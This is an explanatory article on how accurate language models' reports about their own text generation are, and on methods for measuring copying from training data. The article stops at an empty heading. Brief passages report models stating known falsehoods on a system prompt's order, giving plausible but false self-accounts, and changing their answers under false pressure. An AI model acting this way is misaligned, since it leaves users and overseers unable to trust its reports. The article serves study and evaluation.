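# The accuracy of language models' reports about how they generate text

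## How a language model writes, and what it can know about its writing

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Users often ask these assistants how they wrote something, and the assistants answer fluently. A model may state that it composed a paragraph without copying from its training data, or that it calculated a sum by adding the tens before the units. A statement that a model makes about itself is a self-report. An editor worried about plagiarism or an engineer checking a calculation may want to rely on one. Whether they should depends on how the model produced the text and how much information about that process the model could still access when asked.

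### One token at a time

Models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English, most common words are single tokens. Words in other languages more often take several tokens. The widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) shows a German title of 12 words that becomes 27 tokens.

The network computes a probability for every token that could come next, based on the tokens so far, which engineers call the context. In a simplified example, Jurafsky and Martin take the phrase "So long and thanks for" and give "all" a probability of .44, "the" .33, "your" .15 and "that" .08. Software then picks a token, usually by sampling, which means choosing at random in proportion to the probabilities. It draws a random number between 0 and 1 and takes "all" if the number falls below .44, "the" if it falls between .44 and .77, and so on. If the number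 is .31, the software adds "all" to the end of the context and the network runs again on the longer text. Now "the" has a probability of .77, "your" .17, "our" .04 and "of" .02. The process repeats until the software picks a special token that marks the end of the response.

A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each word is. At a temperature of 1, the software uses the probabilities as the network computed them. At 0.5, it in effect squares them and rescales the results to add up to one, so "all" rises from .44 to .58 and "that" drops from .08 to .02. At 2, it in effect takes their square roots and rescales, which puts "all" at .35 and "that" at .15.

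The generation process, meaning everything that turns a prompt into text, thus includes a step outside the network. If the draw had been .60, the phrase would have continued with "the", and the draw would have been the only reason for "the" over "all". A model that later explains why it preferred "the" is explaining, in part, the result of a random draw.

### What training leaves behind

The probabilities depend on the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output for a given input. Developers set them in two broad phases. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web, and after each error an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right token slightly more likely. The pretrained model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of an early GPT model that was asked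 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and responded with a request to explain gravity to a six-year-old.

Post-training is the later stage of training that turns such a text predictor into an assistant. Developers first train the model on instructions paired with good responses. Next, they train it on pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked one as better. Finally, they reward it for correct answers to problems that a program can check, such as mathematics. The second step rewards the response the judge preferred, even if it is false. In one public dataset that Jurafsky and Martin quote, the preferred answer to a question about ketchup includes the claim that all processed foods sold in bottles are called "smoothies" in the United States. This step is especially likely to reward false accounts of how a model produced a text, because the judge normally cannot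 check them against the model's computation and has to go by how they sound.

After training, the weights stay fixed while people use the model. A conversation changes the context and the network's internal calculations, but the model retains nothing from it afterward.

The weights also contain no list of the documents that shaped them. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, has 405 billion weights and learned from more than 15 trillion tokens, or about 37 tokens for each weight. A network of that size can still reproduce some passages word for word, but it can do so without any record of where they came from. So when a model states that a paragraph does not appear in its training data, the statement is not based on a search of that data. A model with a search tool can look up a sentence from its own output. Its statement then rests on the search results and is only as good as the collection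 the tool covers.

### When the question comes afterwards

Suppose a model has written a poem and the user asks how it wrote it. The question is added to the context after the poem, and the network keeps predicting tokens. It can draw only on the visible transcript, the numbers it computes from that transcript, and what it learned in training about AI systems, poems and poets. Many current models also write pages of reasoning before they answer. If the system keeps that reasoning in the context, it is part of the transcript too, so a model that revised the second line there can read the earlier version and truthfully report the change.

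A trace of the model's computation could survive only in the numbers it stores. As the network passes a token through its stack of layers, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at each layer. It stores two of these lists, the token's key and its value, so that it need not recompute them for every new token. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) describes the key as what a token offers to later tokens and the value as the content it contributes. When the model answers a question about its poem, it can therefore draw on keys and values that it computed while writing the poem. Experiments suggest that models can do this in practice. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) planted a concept in the stored numbers and found that a model could sometimes detect it, though success depended heavily on the prompt.

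The access is partial, however. The blog post *information flow in transformers* points out that only some later operations can use a value the network has computed. The order of the layers determines which ones. A result that first appears at the output of layer 40 can influence layer 41 and above at later tokens, but never layers 1 to 40. If it first appears near the top of the stack, few layers remain in which the network could turn it into a description.

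Nothing in a transcript ties it to the model that wrote it, either. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, observe that any model could take over another model's conversation history and act as if it had been in that conversation from the start. If this second model is asked how it wrote the poem, it may well answer, even though it has only computed activations from reading the poem, not from writing it.

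### Where a self-report can come from

A model can base a report about its own writing on five sources: human writing, including writing about AI; the dialogues used in post-training; the developer's instructions; inferences from the transcript; and the model's internal states. One answer may combine several of them.

The influence of human writing is easiest to spot when the report describes something impossible. Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini 1.5 Pro for a short poem about elephants and an account of its creative process. The model listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and claimed to have read the poem aloud several times. It could not do that, and it was not one of the models that draft before answering. Comșa and Shanahan conclude that the account most plausibly imitates the way human authors talk about their work. They allow that parts of it might correspond loosely to something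 in the network. For example, "thinking about the key characteristics of elephants" could refer to activations that represent those characteristics, but they see no reason to believe that such activations caused the sentence. The account also mentions a simple rhyme scheme, which readers can confirm from the poem's rhyming couplets.

Post-training can teach a model what to say about itself. If the example dialogues include an assistant that denies copying, a model trained on them will tend to deny copying, whether or not it has just copied something. Developers can do much the same with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the system adds, unseen by the user, before the user's first message. According to Jurafsky and Martin, the system prompt for Anthropic's Claude is thousands of tokens long and contains descriptions of Claude, including one of Claude as able to explain difficult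 ideas clearly. When Claude tells a user that it is good at explaining difficult ideas, it may be repeating its system prompt.

Inference from the transcript is harder to recognise, because it can look like self-knowledge. Temperature is a good test case because the setting acts on the probabilities after the network has computed them, so the network does not receive it as an input. Comșa and Shanahan nevertheless found that Gemini 1.0 Pro, after writing a sentence about elephants, could sometimes infer from how odd the sentence was whether its temperature was high or low. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) asked four models from OpenAI and Google for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence,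 almost regardless of the real setting. In a second experiment, each model judged the temperature used for its own sentences and for those of the other models. The models did no better on their own, and neither kind of judgement was more accurate than guessing.

Here, "introspection" means only self-reports that draw on internal states, but researchers disagree about the term. Comșa and Shanahan count the correct reports of sampling temperature as a minimal case, since the temperature shaped the sentence and the sentence led to the report. Song and colleagues disagree, giving the example of a sleeper whose temperature someone else takes. If the sleeper wakes, reads the thermometer and announces a fever, the fever caused the announcement, but nobody would call this introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of Anthropic's models, also reserves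 the term for access to internal states. The narrower usage is more practical for anyone judging a self-report, because a reader can make an inference from the transcript, or ask a different model to make it, without trusting the model in question.

The narrower usage requires privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains that in the philosophy of mind, this means a way of knowing one's own current mental states that differs from the way others know them. For a language model, it means knowledge of its own states or tendencies that an outsider with the same text could not have. Song and colleagues add that the model's way of getting this information must be more reliable than any method available to an outsider using the same amount of computation or less, though it need not be perfect.

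### Plausible explanations in people

Psychologists have long studied the gap between explaining oneself and observing oneself. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which was the best. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. None of them mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and virtually all denied that it had affected their choice when the experimenters suggested it. In another study, students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, memorising the pairs doubled the rate of the expected answer (here "Tide") from 10 to 20 percent. The students could recall the pairs but gave other reasons for their answers, such as Tide being the best-known detergent.

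Nisbett and Wilson concluded that when people explain their own responses, they often work out what would plausibly cause such a response rather than consult any memory of the process. Psychologists call the result confabulation, a plausible account of one's own process that is neither drawn from that process nor meant to deceive. The word fits the elephant poem better than "lie" because a lie requires an intention to mislead, and nothing in the episode suggests one.

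The claim about people was probably too sweeping. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that some participants may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people choose repeatedly between homes or films. They worked out from the choices how much weight each person gave to features such as size or plot, and compared these weights with the ones the person reported. In the three studies that measured the correlation between the two, the average was between .57 and .86. The choosers also described their own choices more accurately than observers who had seen every choice they made, which suggests some real introspection. The reliability of human self-explanation seems to vary with the kind of process being explained.

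### Accurate without being introspective

In another experiment described by Nisbett and Wilson, participants read a job application in which the experimenters had varied five details, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. They then reported how each detail had affected their judgements. Their reports about the applicant's intelligence had a correlation of .94 with the true effects, but observers who had never read the application, and only guessed how such details would affect them, reached .98. Both groups were wrong about how the details affected liking for the applicant. The participants were right about intelligence because common beliefs about what makes someone seem intelligent happen to be right. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that a report should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's.

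A model's true statement about itself may not come from introspection. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4o stating that it is GPT-4o from OpenAI, which is true but which the model probably learned from its fine-tuning data or its prompt. A model that reports writing one token at a time is also right, and could have learned this from a textbook. It remains unsettled whether models ever know more about themselves than they learn in these ways, and a survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), describes the evidence for privileged access as mixed. Asking the model more questions will not settle this because, as *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* notes, we cannot distinguish introspection from confabulation through conversation alone.

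What a language model has learned from text about language models is an adequate basis for claims about how they generally behave. It is a poor basis for a claim about one particular output, such as that this paragraph copies nothing, because the model can be wrong about what it has just written even if it knows what such systems usually do.

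## Turning a model's claim into statements that can be checked

Suppose a user asks an assistant how it writes, and it answers, "I write original text, I do not copy my training data, and I avoid extrapolating beyond what I know." This answer makes claims about at least four things: the text, what the model tries to do, how its answers relate to its training data, and the computation behind them. Any of these claims can be true while the others are false, and no single test can check all of them.

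The present tense also makes a claim like "I do not copy" ambiguous. It can mean that the model never copies, that it rarely does, or that it did not copy in the text above. One copied sentence refutes "never" but is almost no evidence against "rarely", so anyone checking the claim has to choose a meaning first.

### Four claims in one sentence

The statement "I do not copy my training data" can be read as a claim that the model's output contains no long passage that also appears in that data. To check this, we have to define "long". If it means at least 50 characters, or about eight or nine English words, a single match refutes the claim. Confirming the claim is harder, because few developers publish their training data for others to search.

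The same words can also mean that the model tries not to copy. It is not obvious what trying amounts to in a language model, but on a modest reading the claim is true if the model reproduces less text when it should write something new than when it is free to quote. To test this, an experimenter picks passages that the model can recite, asks for a quotation in some prompts and for original writing on the same subject in others, and compares how much of each passage turns up. If the amounts are equal, there is little reason to think the model has this aim. A model that does have it may still copy, and a text may contain no long copied passages for some other reason, for instance because it describes last night's football game, which the training data doesn't cover.

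"I avoid extrapolating beyond what I know" is the vaguest part. Most readers will probably take it to mean that the model admits ignorance instead of guessing. That is false if a tester asks where an invented novelist was born and the model names a town. In machine learning, though, extrapolation concerns position relative to the training data. In the geometric sense, a model extrapolates when it handles a new point outside the convex hull of that data, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the data points. The claim is then true if the model answers only prompts that fall inside this region. Even a model that always admits ignorance when it doesn't know an answer could extrapolate constantly in this sense. To refute the geometric version, a tester would have to represent the prompt and the training data as points and show that the model answered a prompt from outside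 the region, and the result would depend on the representation chosen.

Finally, "I write original text" suggests that the model composes its sentences rather than recalling them. It is true if the computation behind the text did not rely on memorised passages. Researchers cannot determine this from the finished text alone. A model might recall a passage but change every sixth word, so that a search for 50-character matches would miss it. Or it might produce a common sentence without having memorised any one source for it. Evidence against the claim has to come from the computation. For example, researchers might suppress the part of the network they have linked to a memorised passage and find that the model can no longer produce the text.

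If an editor runs a paragraph through a plagiarism checker and finds no matches, the result supports the claim about output, but only for that paragraph and the texts in the checker's collection. It doesn't show whether the claims about aim, position and mechanism are true.

### Rules that read like descriptions

Developers give their models rules about copying, and in part of the composite claim, the model may be repeating one of these rules as if it were describing what it does.

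Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a German documentation page, gives the English text of a system prompt for the Claude apps. The prompt contains the words "Claude does not reproduce song lyrics, poems, or passages from books and articles". Anthropic means this as an instruction, but grammatically it is a statement of fact. In the first person, it becomes a self-report very close to the middle of the composite claim. The model could produce that self-report without any information about its own writing.

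The sentence would not accurately describe even a model that obeyed the rule perfectly. The same paragraph permits lyrics and poems first published before 1929, such as a Keats ode. Keats's odes are almost certainly in the training data, so a model that recites one on request follows the rule but still copies its training data. Most of the paragraph is about people who ask for a protected work, including those who paste in a song line by line and call it their own. It gives Claude no way to notice when it borrows a sentence in an essay without being asked to copy anything.

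OpenAI (2025) words its rule as an obligation in its Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave. The assistant "must respect creators, their work, and their intellectual property rights". In one example, a user asks for the lyrics of a song that is not in the public domain. The compliant answer declines to give them in full and offers an analysis of the themes.

"Must respect" states a requirement, not an observation. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as partly a target, usually set up to three months ahead of current behaviour, and gives several reasons why the models fall short of it. Training may lag behind the text or accidentally teach contrary behaviour, and it can never cover every situation. A model may also learn to give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave wrongly in new situations.

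Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, measured how often models comply with the Model Spec, using 596 test prompts that cover 225 of its points. GPT-4o complied in 72 percent of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89 percent and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87 percent. GPT-5 Thinking, the top scorer, also graded the answers, including its own, which could bias the results, although the researchers compared its verdicts with human labels on sample responses. They warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, and the overall figures do not measure copying separately. Some rules may have no score. *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that it can be unclear whether a behaviour in a developer's specification has a matching evaluation.

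The history of the lyrics rule is another reason not to read it as a finding about Claude. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) compared the prompt with its predecessor and found that the passage on lyrics was new. It appeared within days of the news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic for training on databases of lyrics, and Willison doubts that this was a coincidence. Anthropic also has an agreement with major music publishers that requires it to maintain safeguards against generating copyrighted lyrics, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude chatbot can no longer quote your favorite songs*. The rule therefore reflects a legal risk, and it may even indicate that the model has a tendency to reproduce lyrics. In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, Willison (2025) suggested that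 one can often read a system prompt as a list of things the model used to do before it was told not to.

Developers also use system prompts to supply facts. The prompt in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) describes how Anthropic suspended access to two related models in June 2026 and says that Claude knows of these events "only from this notice". A model can also repeat false statements from its prompt. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often obeys a system prompt that tells it to state something it knows is untrue.

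Reading the published prompt is a sensible first step, but it may not show where a model's statement came from. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending conversations, the model gave detailed rules for using it, although the published prompt no longer mentions the tool. The model attributed the rules to unpublished blocks of text, and Willison accepted this. But that explanation is also a self-report, and the model might have learned the rules in training instead.

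Developers who use a model through its API can test the influence of a rule directly because they write the system prompt. They can request the same texts with and without a rule against copying, and ask the model each time whether it copies. If the claim "I do not copy" appears only with the rule, but the amount of copied text is the same either way, the claim came from the rule. If the model copies more without the rule, the rule was having an effect, which gives some support to the claim about aim.

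### Tracing a stock phrase to its source

A phrase that a model learned in post-training is harder to trace than one from a system prompt, because the weights contain no text to read. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, a study of what models state about their own consciousness, Šekrst (2026) got around this by using two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo 2, whose developers had released snapshots from different points in training. Šekrst gave the same forty test items to 66 pretraining snapshots and to the later stages of OLMo 2, collected about 90,000 continuations, and counted relevant phrases in four collections of training text.

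The counts below are occurrences per billion tokens. The Pile and Dolma are pretraining datasets, and Dolma is newer and includes chatbot transcripts. The other two datasets are from OLMo 2's post-training. One contains example dialogues, and the other contains pairs of responses with one marked as better.

| Phrase | Pile | Dolma | Example dialogues | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
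| "I don't have feelings" | 2.36 | 2.94 | 175 | 203 |
| "I don't have time" | 226 | 366 | 106 | 165 |

The usual opening of a chatbot's denial is thousands of times more common in the example dialogues than in either pretraining collection, while an everyday phrase such as "I don't have time" is rarer in the dialogues. The models' behaviour also changed when they were trained on these dialogues. OLMo 2 referred to itself as an AI in 1.8 percent of continuations after pretraining on four trillion tokens, and in 31.1 percent after training on the example dialogues, which contain only about 0.65 billion tokens. Training on the preference pairs then reduced the rate at which it claimed to be conscious, when asked directly, from 25.2 to 12.4 percent. Šekrst had expected the chatbot transcripts in Dolma to teach the model the denial during pretraining, but they did not.

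These results are about consciousness and apply to claims about writing only by analogy. Šekrst did not count phrases about copying, and the models, with at most 1.4 billion weights, are tiny by current standards. The analogy is still reasonable, because a denial of copying is just as easy to put into example dialogues, and a developer facing lawsuits has an obvious motive to put it there. Anyone could search the published dialogues for sentences like "I don't copy". One important difference is that a developer with access to the training data could check a denial of copying and reward the model only when it is true, whereas nobody can check a denial of consciousness against the facts.

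A model's statement can be true even if the model learned it from its training data. Šekrst points out that people also learn from others how to talk about their feelings, and that their reports are useful because independent evidence shows that the reports depend on the feelings. A model that learned from example dialogues to deny copying may be right, but its denial needs separate evidence, and so does an admission of copying that a model has learned to make.

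### How to ask

Before testing a model's claim, a tester has to establish what the model claims, and one answer isn't enough because software samples each answer at random. Even five identical answers are weak evidence that the model answers consistently, since a model that gives an answer only 55 percent of the time will still give it five times in a row in about one series out of 20. A run of 25 identical answers would be that likely only if the model gave the answer about 89 percent of the time.

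The questions should also vary in wording. A model that tends to agree will contradict itself when asked both "Did you copy any of this?" and "Is all of this your own wording?", because a "yes" to one means a "no" to the other. At least one version should assume something that contradicts the model's usual answer, such as "Which sentences did you take from your training data?"

Whether a claim can be a report also depends on when the model makes it. Before the model writes, "I will not copy" can only be a promise or a forecast, but afterwards the model can draw on the text, so a statement about it could in principle be a report. If the model gives the same answer word for word before and after writing, the text probably had little effect on the second answer. Pasting the text into a new conversation without naming its author also helps, because in the original conversation the model may simply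 stay consistent with its earlier assurances.

Specific questions work better than general ones, mainly because someone can check the answers. "Does the second paragraph contain ten or more consecutive words from a published book?" has a clear standard, unlike "Are you original?" If the model says yes, the questioner can then ask which book.

It is hard to tell what a rating from 0 to 9 measures, though it looks even more specific. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) studied ratings of four emotional or mental states, such as happiness and focus, in eight models with 1 to 27 billion weights. For each state, they built a probe that measures the model's activations along a direction separating, for example, happy responses from sad ones. They then had each model hold 100 conversations of ten turns. At every turn, they asked the model to rate its current state and took probe readings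 before and after the question.

The ratings were only weakly related to the state before the question. Even among the combinations of model and state where the two were clearly related, the earlier probe reading explained only 2.0 percent of the variation in the ratings, compared with 13.6 percent for readings taken after the question. Asking the question changed the probe reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with the start of an ordinary reply, and a neutral question about the length of the last response changed it just as much. The rating was most closely related to the probe for the state it was supposed to describe in only 9 of 32 combinations. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction moved the ratings the expected way in 25 of the 32 combinations, so the ratings were not entirely made up. Larger models' ratings did not track the earlier state any better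 than those of smaller models.

Martorell and Bianchi used one wording per state, did not let the models reason before answering, and did not ask about originality. Still, a model's rating of "9 out of 9 for originality" may reflect the question more than the writing. They also never left a rating question or its answer in the conversation, so no question could influence a later one. A user can take much the same precaution throughout the procedure by returning to the same point in the conversation before each new question.

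### What an unstable claim looks like

In Šekrst's study, the finished version of OLMo 2 gave different answers about whether it was conscious depending on the prompt. Asked plainly, it answered no in 23 of 25 attempts. When asked for one word and no hedging, it answered no 15 times and yes 9 times. When told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it answered yes 19 times. Asked for a diary entry as itself, it described a human day in 24 of 25 entries, with riverside walks and birdsong. In a separate set of items, Šekrst removed the markers that show whose turn it is to speak, and the rate at which the model claimed to be conscious in response to direct questions rose from 8.0 to 32.4 percent.

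A request for a diary entry arguably invites fiction, so the diary result is weak evidence by itself. The one-word question is a better test because it requests the same information without hinting at an answer. If the answer still changes, it depends on the phrasing, and none of the answers is reliable, including the plain "no".

A denial of copying can fail in the same way. An editor might tell the model that a colleague has found its second sentence in a published novel, when no colleague has looked. If the model then apologises for copying the sentence, it has changed its account though nobody has produced any evidence. Neither the denial nor the apology is then strong evidence of whether the model copied the sentence, so the editor should search for it instead.

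A claim that passes these checks may still be uninformative, because a model can learn to give the same denial however the question is worded. One way to test for this is to ask the model whether an essay it has just written copies anything, then have it recite a Keats ode and ask the same question about the ode. If it gives the same denial both times, the denial does not depend on the text.

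## Measuring how much of a text is copied from training data

Checking a model's denial of copying requires an independent measure of how much it copied. Researchers get one by comparing the text with a large collection of existing writing and counting the passages that appear in both. This measures reproduction, which occurs when a model's output contains text from its training data. Memorisation is a property the model has before it writes anything, so a model may have memorised a novel that nobody ever asks it to reproduce. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, describe memorisation as the model placing unusually high probability on particular sequences from its training data.

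### Searching trillions of words

Researchers first choose a reference collection to compare the model's output against. The model's own training data would be best, but few developers publish theirs, so researchers usually use text from the web instead. Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta against 10 terabytes of web text. Their collection ended in March 2022, about two years before the training data of the newest of these models.

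The choice of text collection may reverse a result. In *Beyond Memorization*, Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025) checked the writing of the open model OLMo-7B against its own training data and found that post-training made the writing more original. An earlier study that searched web text instead reported that post-training makes models less original. Padmakumar and colleagues suspect the different collections explain the disagreement, though they could compare only one model before and after post-training.

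A program can't read through terabytes of text for every sentence it checks, so it needs an index. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the text collection, sorted by the text that runs from that position to the end. If the collection is "aabaca", the texts that start at its six positions are, in alphabetical order, "a", "aabaca", "abaca", "aca", "baca" and "ca". The suffix array stores only their starting positions, which are 6, 1, 2, 4, 3 and 5.

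Because the list is sorted, all occurrences of a string are next to each other. For example, the four occurrences of "a" are the first four entries. To find a string, the program checks the middle of the list, works out which half to search next, and repeats. About 40 steps are enough for a trillion entries. The index for a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens took two days to build and fills about 10 terabytes, but a program can then count the occurrences of any string in less than 20 milliseconds on average.

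*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses the same sorted list to find the longest match that begins at a given point in a model's answer. Suppose the answer continues with "abba" from that point. This string doesn't occur in "aabaca", but the program can find where it would go in the list, between "abaca" and "aca". One of these two neighbours must share the longest beginning with it. Here "abaca" does, sharing "ab", so the longest match is "ab". The program repeats this for every starting point in the answer.

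### Tracing an answer when the training data are public

OLMoTrace can search a model's complete training data because the Allen Institute for AI publishes the data for its OLMo models. For OLMo 2 32B Instruct, the data consists of 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens, including the dialogues from post-training.

OLMoTrace first finds the longest stretches of an answer that occur word for word in the training data, and keeps those that are long and contain unusual words. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch, merges overlapping stretches, and ranks the documents by their relevance to the conversation. This takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of roughly 450 tokens. In one example, an OLMo model wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, and OLMoTrace matched the words "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits.

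With OLMoTrace, a user of an OLMo model can refute a false claim that "this sentence is not in my training data" within seconds. Confirming a true one is harder, because OLMoTrace displays only some of the matches it finds. It keeps one matching passage for every 20 tokens of the answer, so a sentence without a highlight may still have a match, and the highlighted share of an answer doesn't measure how much was copied. A match also doesn't show where the model got its words. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matching documents as causes of the answer or as evidence that it is true.

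### From matches to a score

Every text shares words and short phrases with a large collection of other texts, so a tester has to set a minimum length for a match. Aerni and colleagues chose 50 characters. Earlier studies of deliberate attempts to extract training data used 50 tokens, or 150 to 200 characters, but ordinary requests produce shorter copies.

The tester also has to exclude text that the model copied from the prompt. If a user pastes in a famous quotation and asks for an essay about it, the model may repeat the quotation from the prompt. It could do the same with a sentence that appears nowhere in its training data.

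The overlap rate is the share of a text's characters that lie in matches of at least 50 characters. If an answer of 1,200 characters contains three separate matches, of 62, 55 and 48 characters, the third is too short to count. The other two total 117 characters, so the rate is 117/1,200, or 9.75 percent. If 10 characters of the second match came from the prompt, only 45 remain, so this match no longer counts either and the rate falls to 62/1,200, or 5.2 percent.

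Aerni and colleagues subtract the characters that come from the prompt only to decide whether a match counts. A match that counts contributes all of its characters. If the 10 characters from the prompt had been in the first match instead, 52 of its 62 characters would have remained, enough for the match to count. All 62 would still have been included, and the rate would have stayed at 9.75 percent.

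The minimum length can affect the overlap rate more than the prompt does. Without subtraction, the same answer has a rate of 13.75 percent if the minimum is 45 characters, 5.2 percent if it is 60, and zero if it is 100. Two overlap rates are comparable only if the testers used the same minimum and similar collections.

Whether 9.75 percent is a lot depends on how much people's writing overlaps with the collection when they do the same task. Aerni and colleagues gave models 1,000 story prompts from a Reddit forum and compared the results with the stories people had posted there. They used only posts newer than both the collection and the models' training data, since an older post might have been in the collection and matched itself.

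Their comparison for film reviews shows that plagiarism in the human-written texts can also distort the results. The reviews by people had an average overlap rate of more than 7 percent, although the median was zero. Of the 135 reviews with an overlap of at least 80 percent, the researchers found that 101 contained copies of older reviews from the same site and 21 were copies of reviews from other sites. The high average came from this copying, not from people often hitting on the same words by chance.

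### Other measures for other claims

The overlap rate is useful for checking claims about a single finished text. Researchers use other measures to check claims about how a model combines words, whether it can recite a book, or what it has memorised.

| Measure | What it measures | Claim it can test |
|---|---|---|
| N-gram novelty | Share of a text's short word sequences that are new | "I combine words in new ways" |
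| Overlap rate | Share of a text's characters that lie in long matches | "This text contains no long copied passages" |
| Near-verbatim recall | Share of a book's words that the output reproduces in long, nearly exact passages | "I can't recite this book" |
| Passage probability | Chance that the model continues a prompt with a given passage | "I haven't memorised this passage" |

An n-gram is a sequence of n words or tokens, and n-gram novelty is the share of a text's n-grams that don't occur in the training data. McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021) introduced a set of novelty tests called RAVEN in *How much do language models copy from their training data?* GPT-2 was then the largest model whose training data they could get. They also counted an n-gram as copied if it had already appeared in the prompt or earlier in the model's own text. In human text from Wikipedia, 31 percent of three-word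 sequences were new, compared with 17 to 22 percent in the output of models trained on Wikipedia. For sequences of more than six words, the models' text was more novel than the human text. A high average novelty doesn't rule out long copies, since GPT-2 sometimes copied passages of over 1,000 words.

Later studies have also used n-gram novelty. Padmakumar and colleagues used n-grams of length four to six, because almost no shorter sequences are new and almost all longer ones are. Words in random order would score extremely well on novelty, so they combined it with a rating of quality. When they raised the temperature of OLMo-7B, its writing became steadily more original, but the loss of quality eventually outweighed the gain in originality.

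Whole books need a different approach, since a model may follow the original for pages while changing an occasional word. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, begin with blocks of words that are identical in the book and the output. Their program joins neighbouring blocks if the gap between them is at most two words, then discards blocks shorter than 20 words. It then joins blocks across gaps of up to ten words and discards those shorter than 100. Near-verbatim recall is the number of matching words in the remaining blocks divided by the number of words in the book. If a model writes 80 words of a novel, changes one word and continues correctly for another 60, the program counts 140 words, while an exact search with a minimum of 100 words would count none.

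Because the calculation divides by the length of the book, recall can be low even when the model only copies. An answer of 2,000 words copied from a 50,000-word novel has an overlap rate of 100 percent but a recall of only 4 percent. Low recall also doesn't prove that a model can't recite the book, since another prompt might have worked. Lemley and Cooper describe a test in which Llama 3.1 70B received the opening of Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which was in its training data. The model invented a continuation, although it named characters who did not appear in the prompt. It may still have memorised parts of the novel.

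### When a probability is evidence of memorisation

A tester can calculate how likely a model is to reproduce a passage without waiting for it to do so. The tester splits the passage in two, gives the model the first part, and multiplies the probabilities it assigns to each token of the second. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of .96, the model would reproduce the second part exactly in about one of eight attempts (a probability of about .13). At .80 per token, it would do so about once in 70,000 attempts. The method requires access to the model's probabilities, which companies usually don't give to users of their chatbots.

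Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, calculated the probability that an early Llama model with 13 billion weights would continue a passage from *The Great Gatsby* exactly. It was 0.1431. A test that always chose the most likely next token would have missed the exact continuation, because the model then produces a slightly different version.

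Some text is so predictable that a model can complete it without having memorised it. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) therefore compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B with 5,000 from entries dated after its training data ended. The model completed the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.54 percent of the older passages and about 1.84 percent of the newer ones, which it could not have memorised. Predictability could account for roughly 24 percent of the apparent cases of memorisation. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74 and 0.04 percent, so an exact match of that length is much stronger evidence of memorisation.

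Comparing text from the training data with text outside it also shows that some tests can't tell whether a model has memorized a passage. A model asked to repeat a passage does so equally well whether or not the passage was in its training data. Another method searches for a short prompt that makes the model produce a particular sentence. It worked on Llama 2 with a well-known remark by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also with something the basketball player Jalen Brunson said in 2026, long after the model was trained.

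For a book, the researchers compared the probabilities with those for a later book by the same author. Arthur Conan Doyle's Sherlock Holmes stories have no such later book, so a tester would have to use other authors' mysteries and say so. A result for one book also doesn't carry over to another. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 200 books on 14 models and found large differences between books and between models.

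A passage can count as memorised by this test and still never appear in an answer. In the comparisons with later books, the highest probability that Llama 3.1 70B gave to text it had not learned from was between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, depending on the author, and anything above that level counts as memorised. A tester would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. If a model says it hasn't memorised any of the book, such a passage proves it wrong, but the passage is no evidence against a claim that the model doesn't reproduce the book.

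### What the numbers leave out

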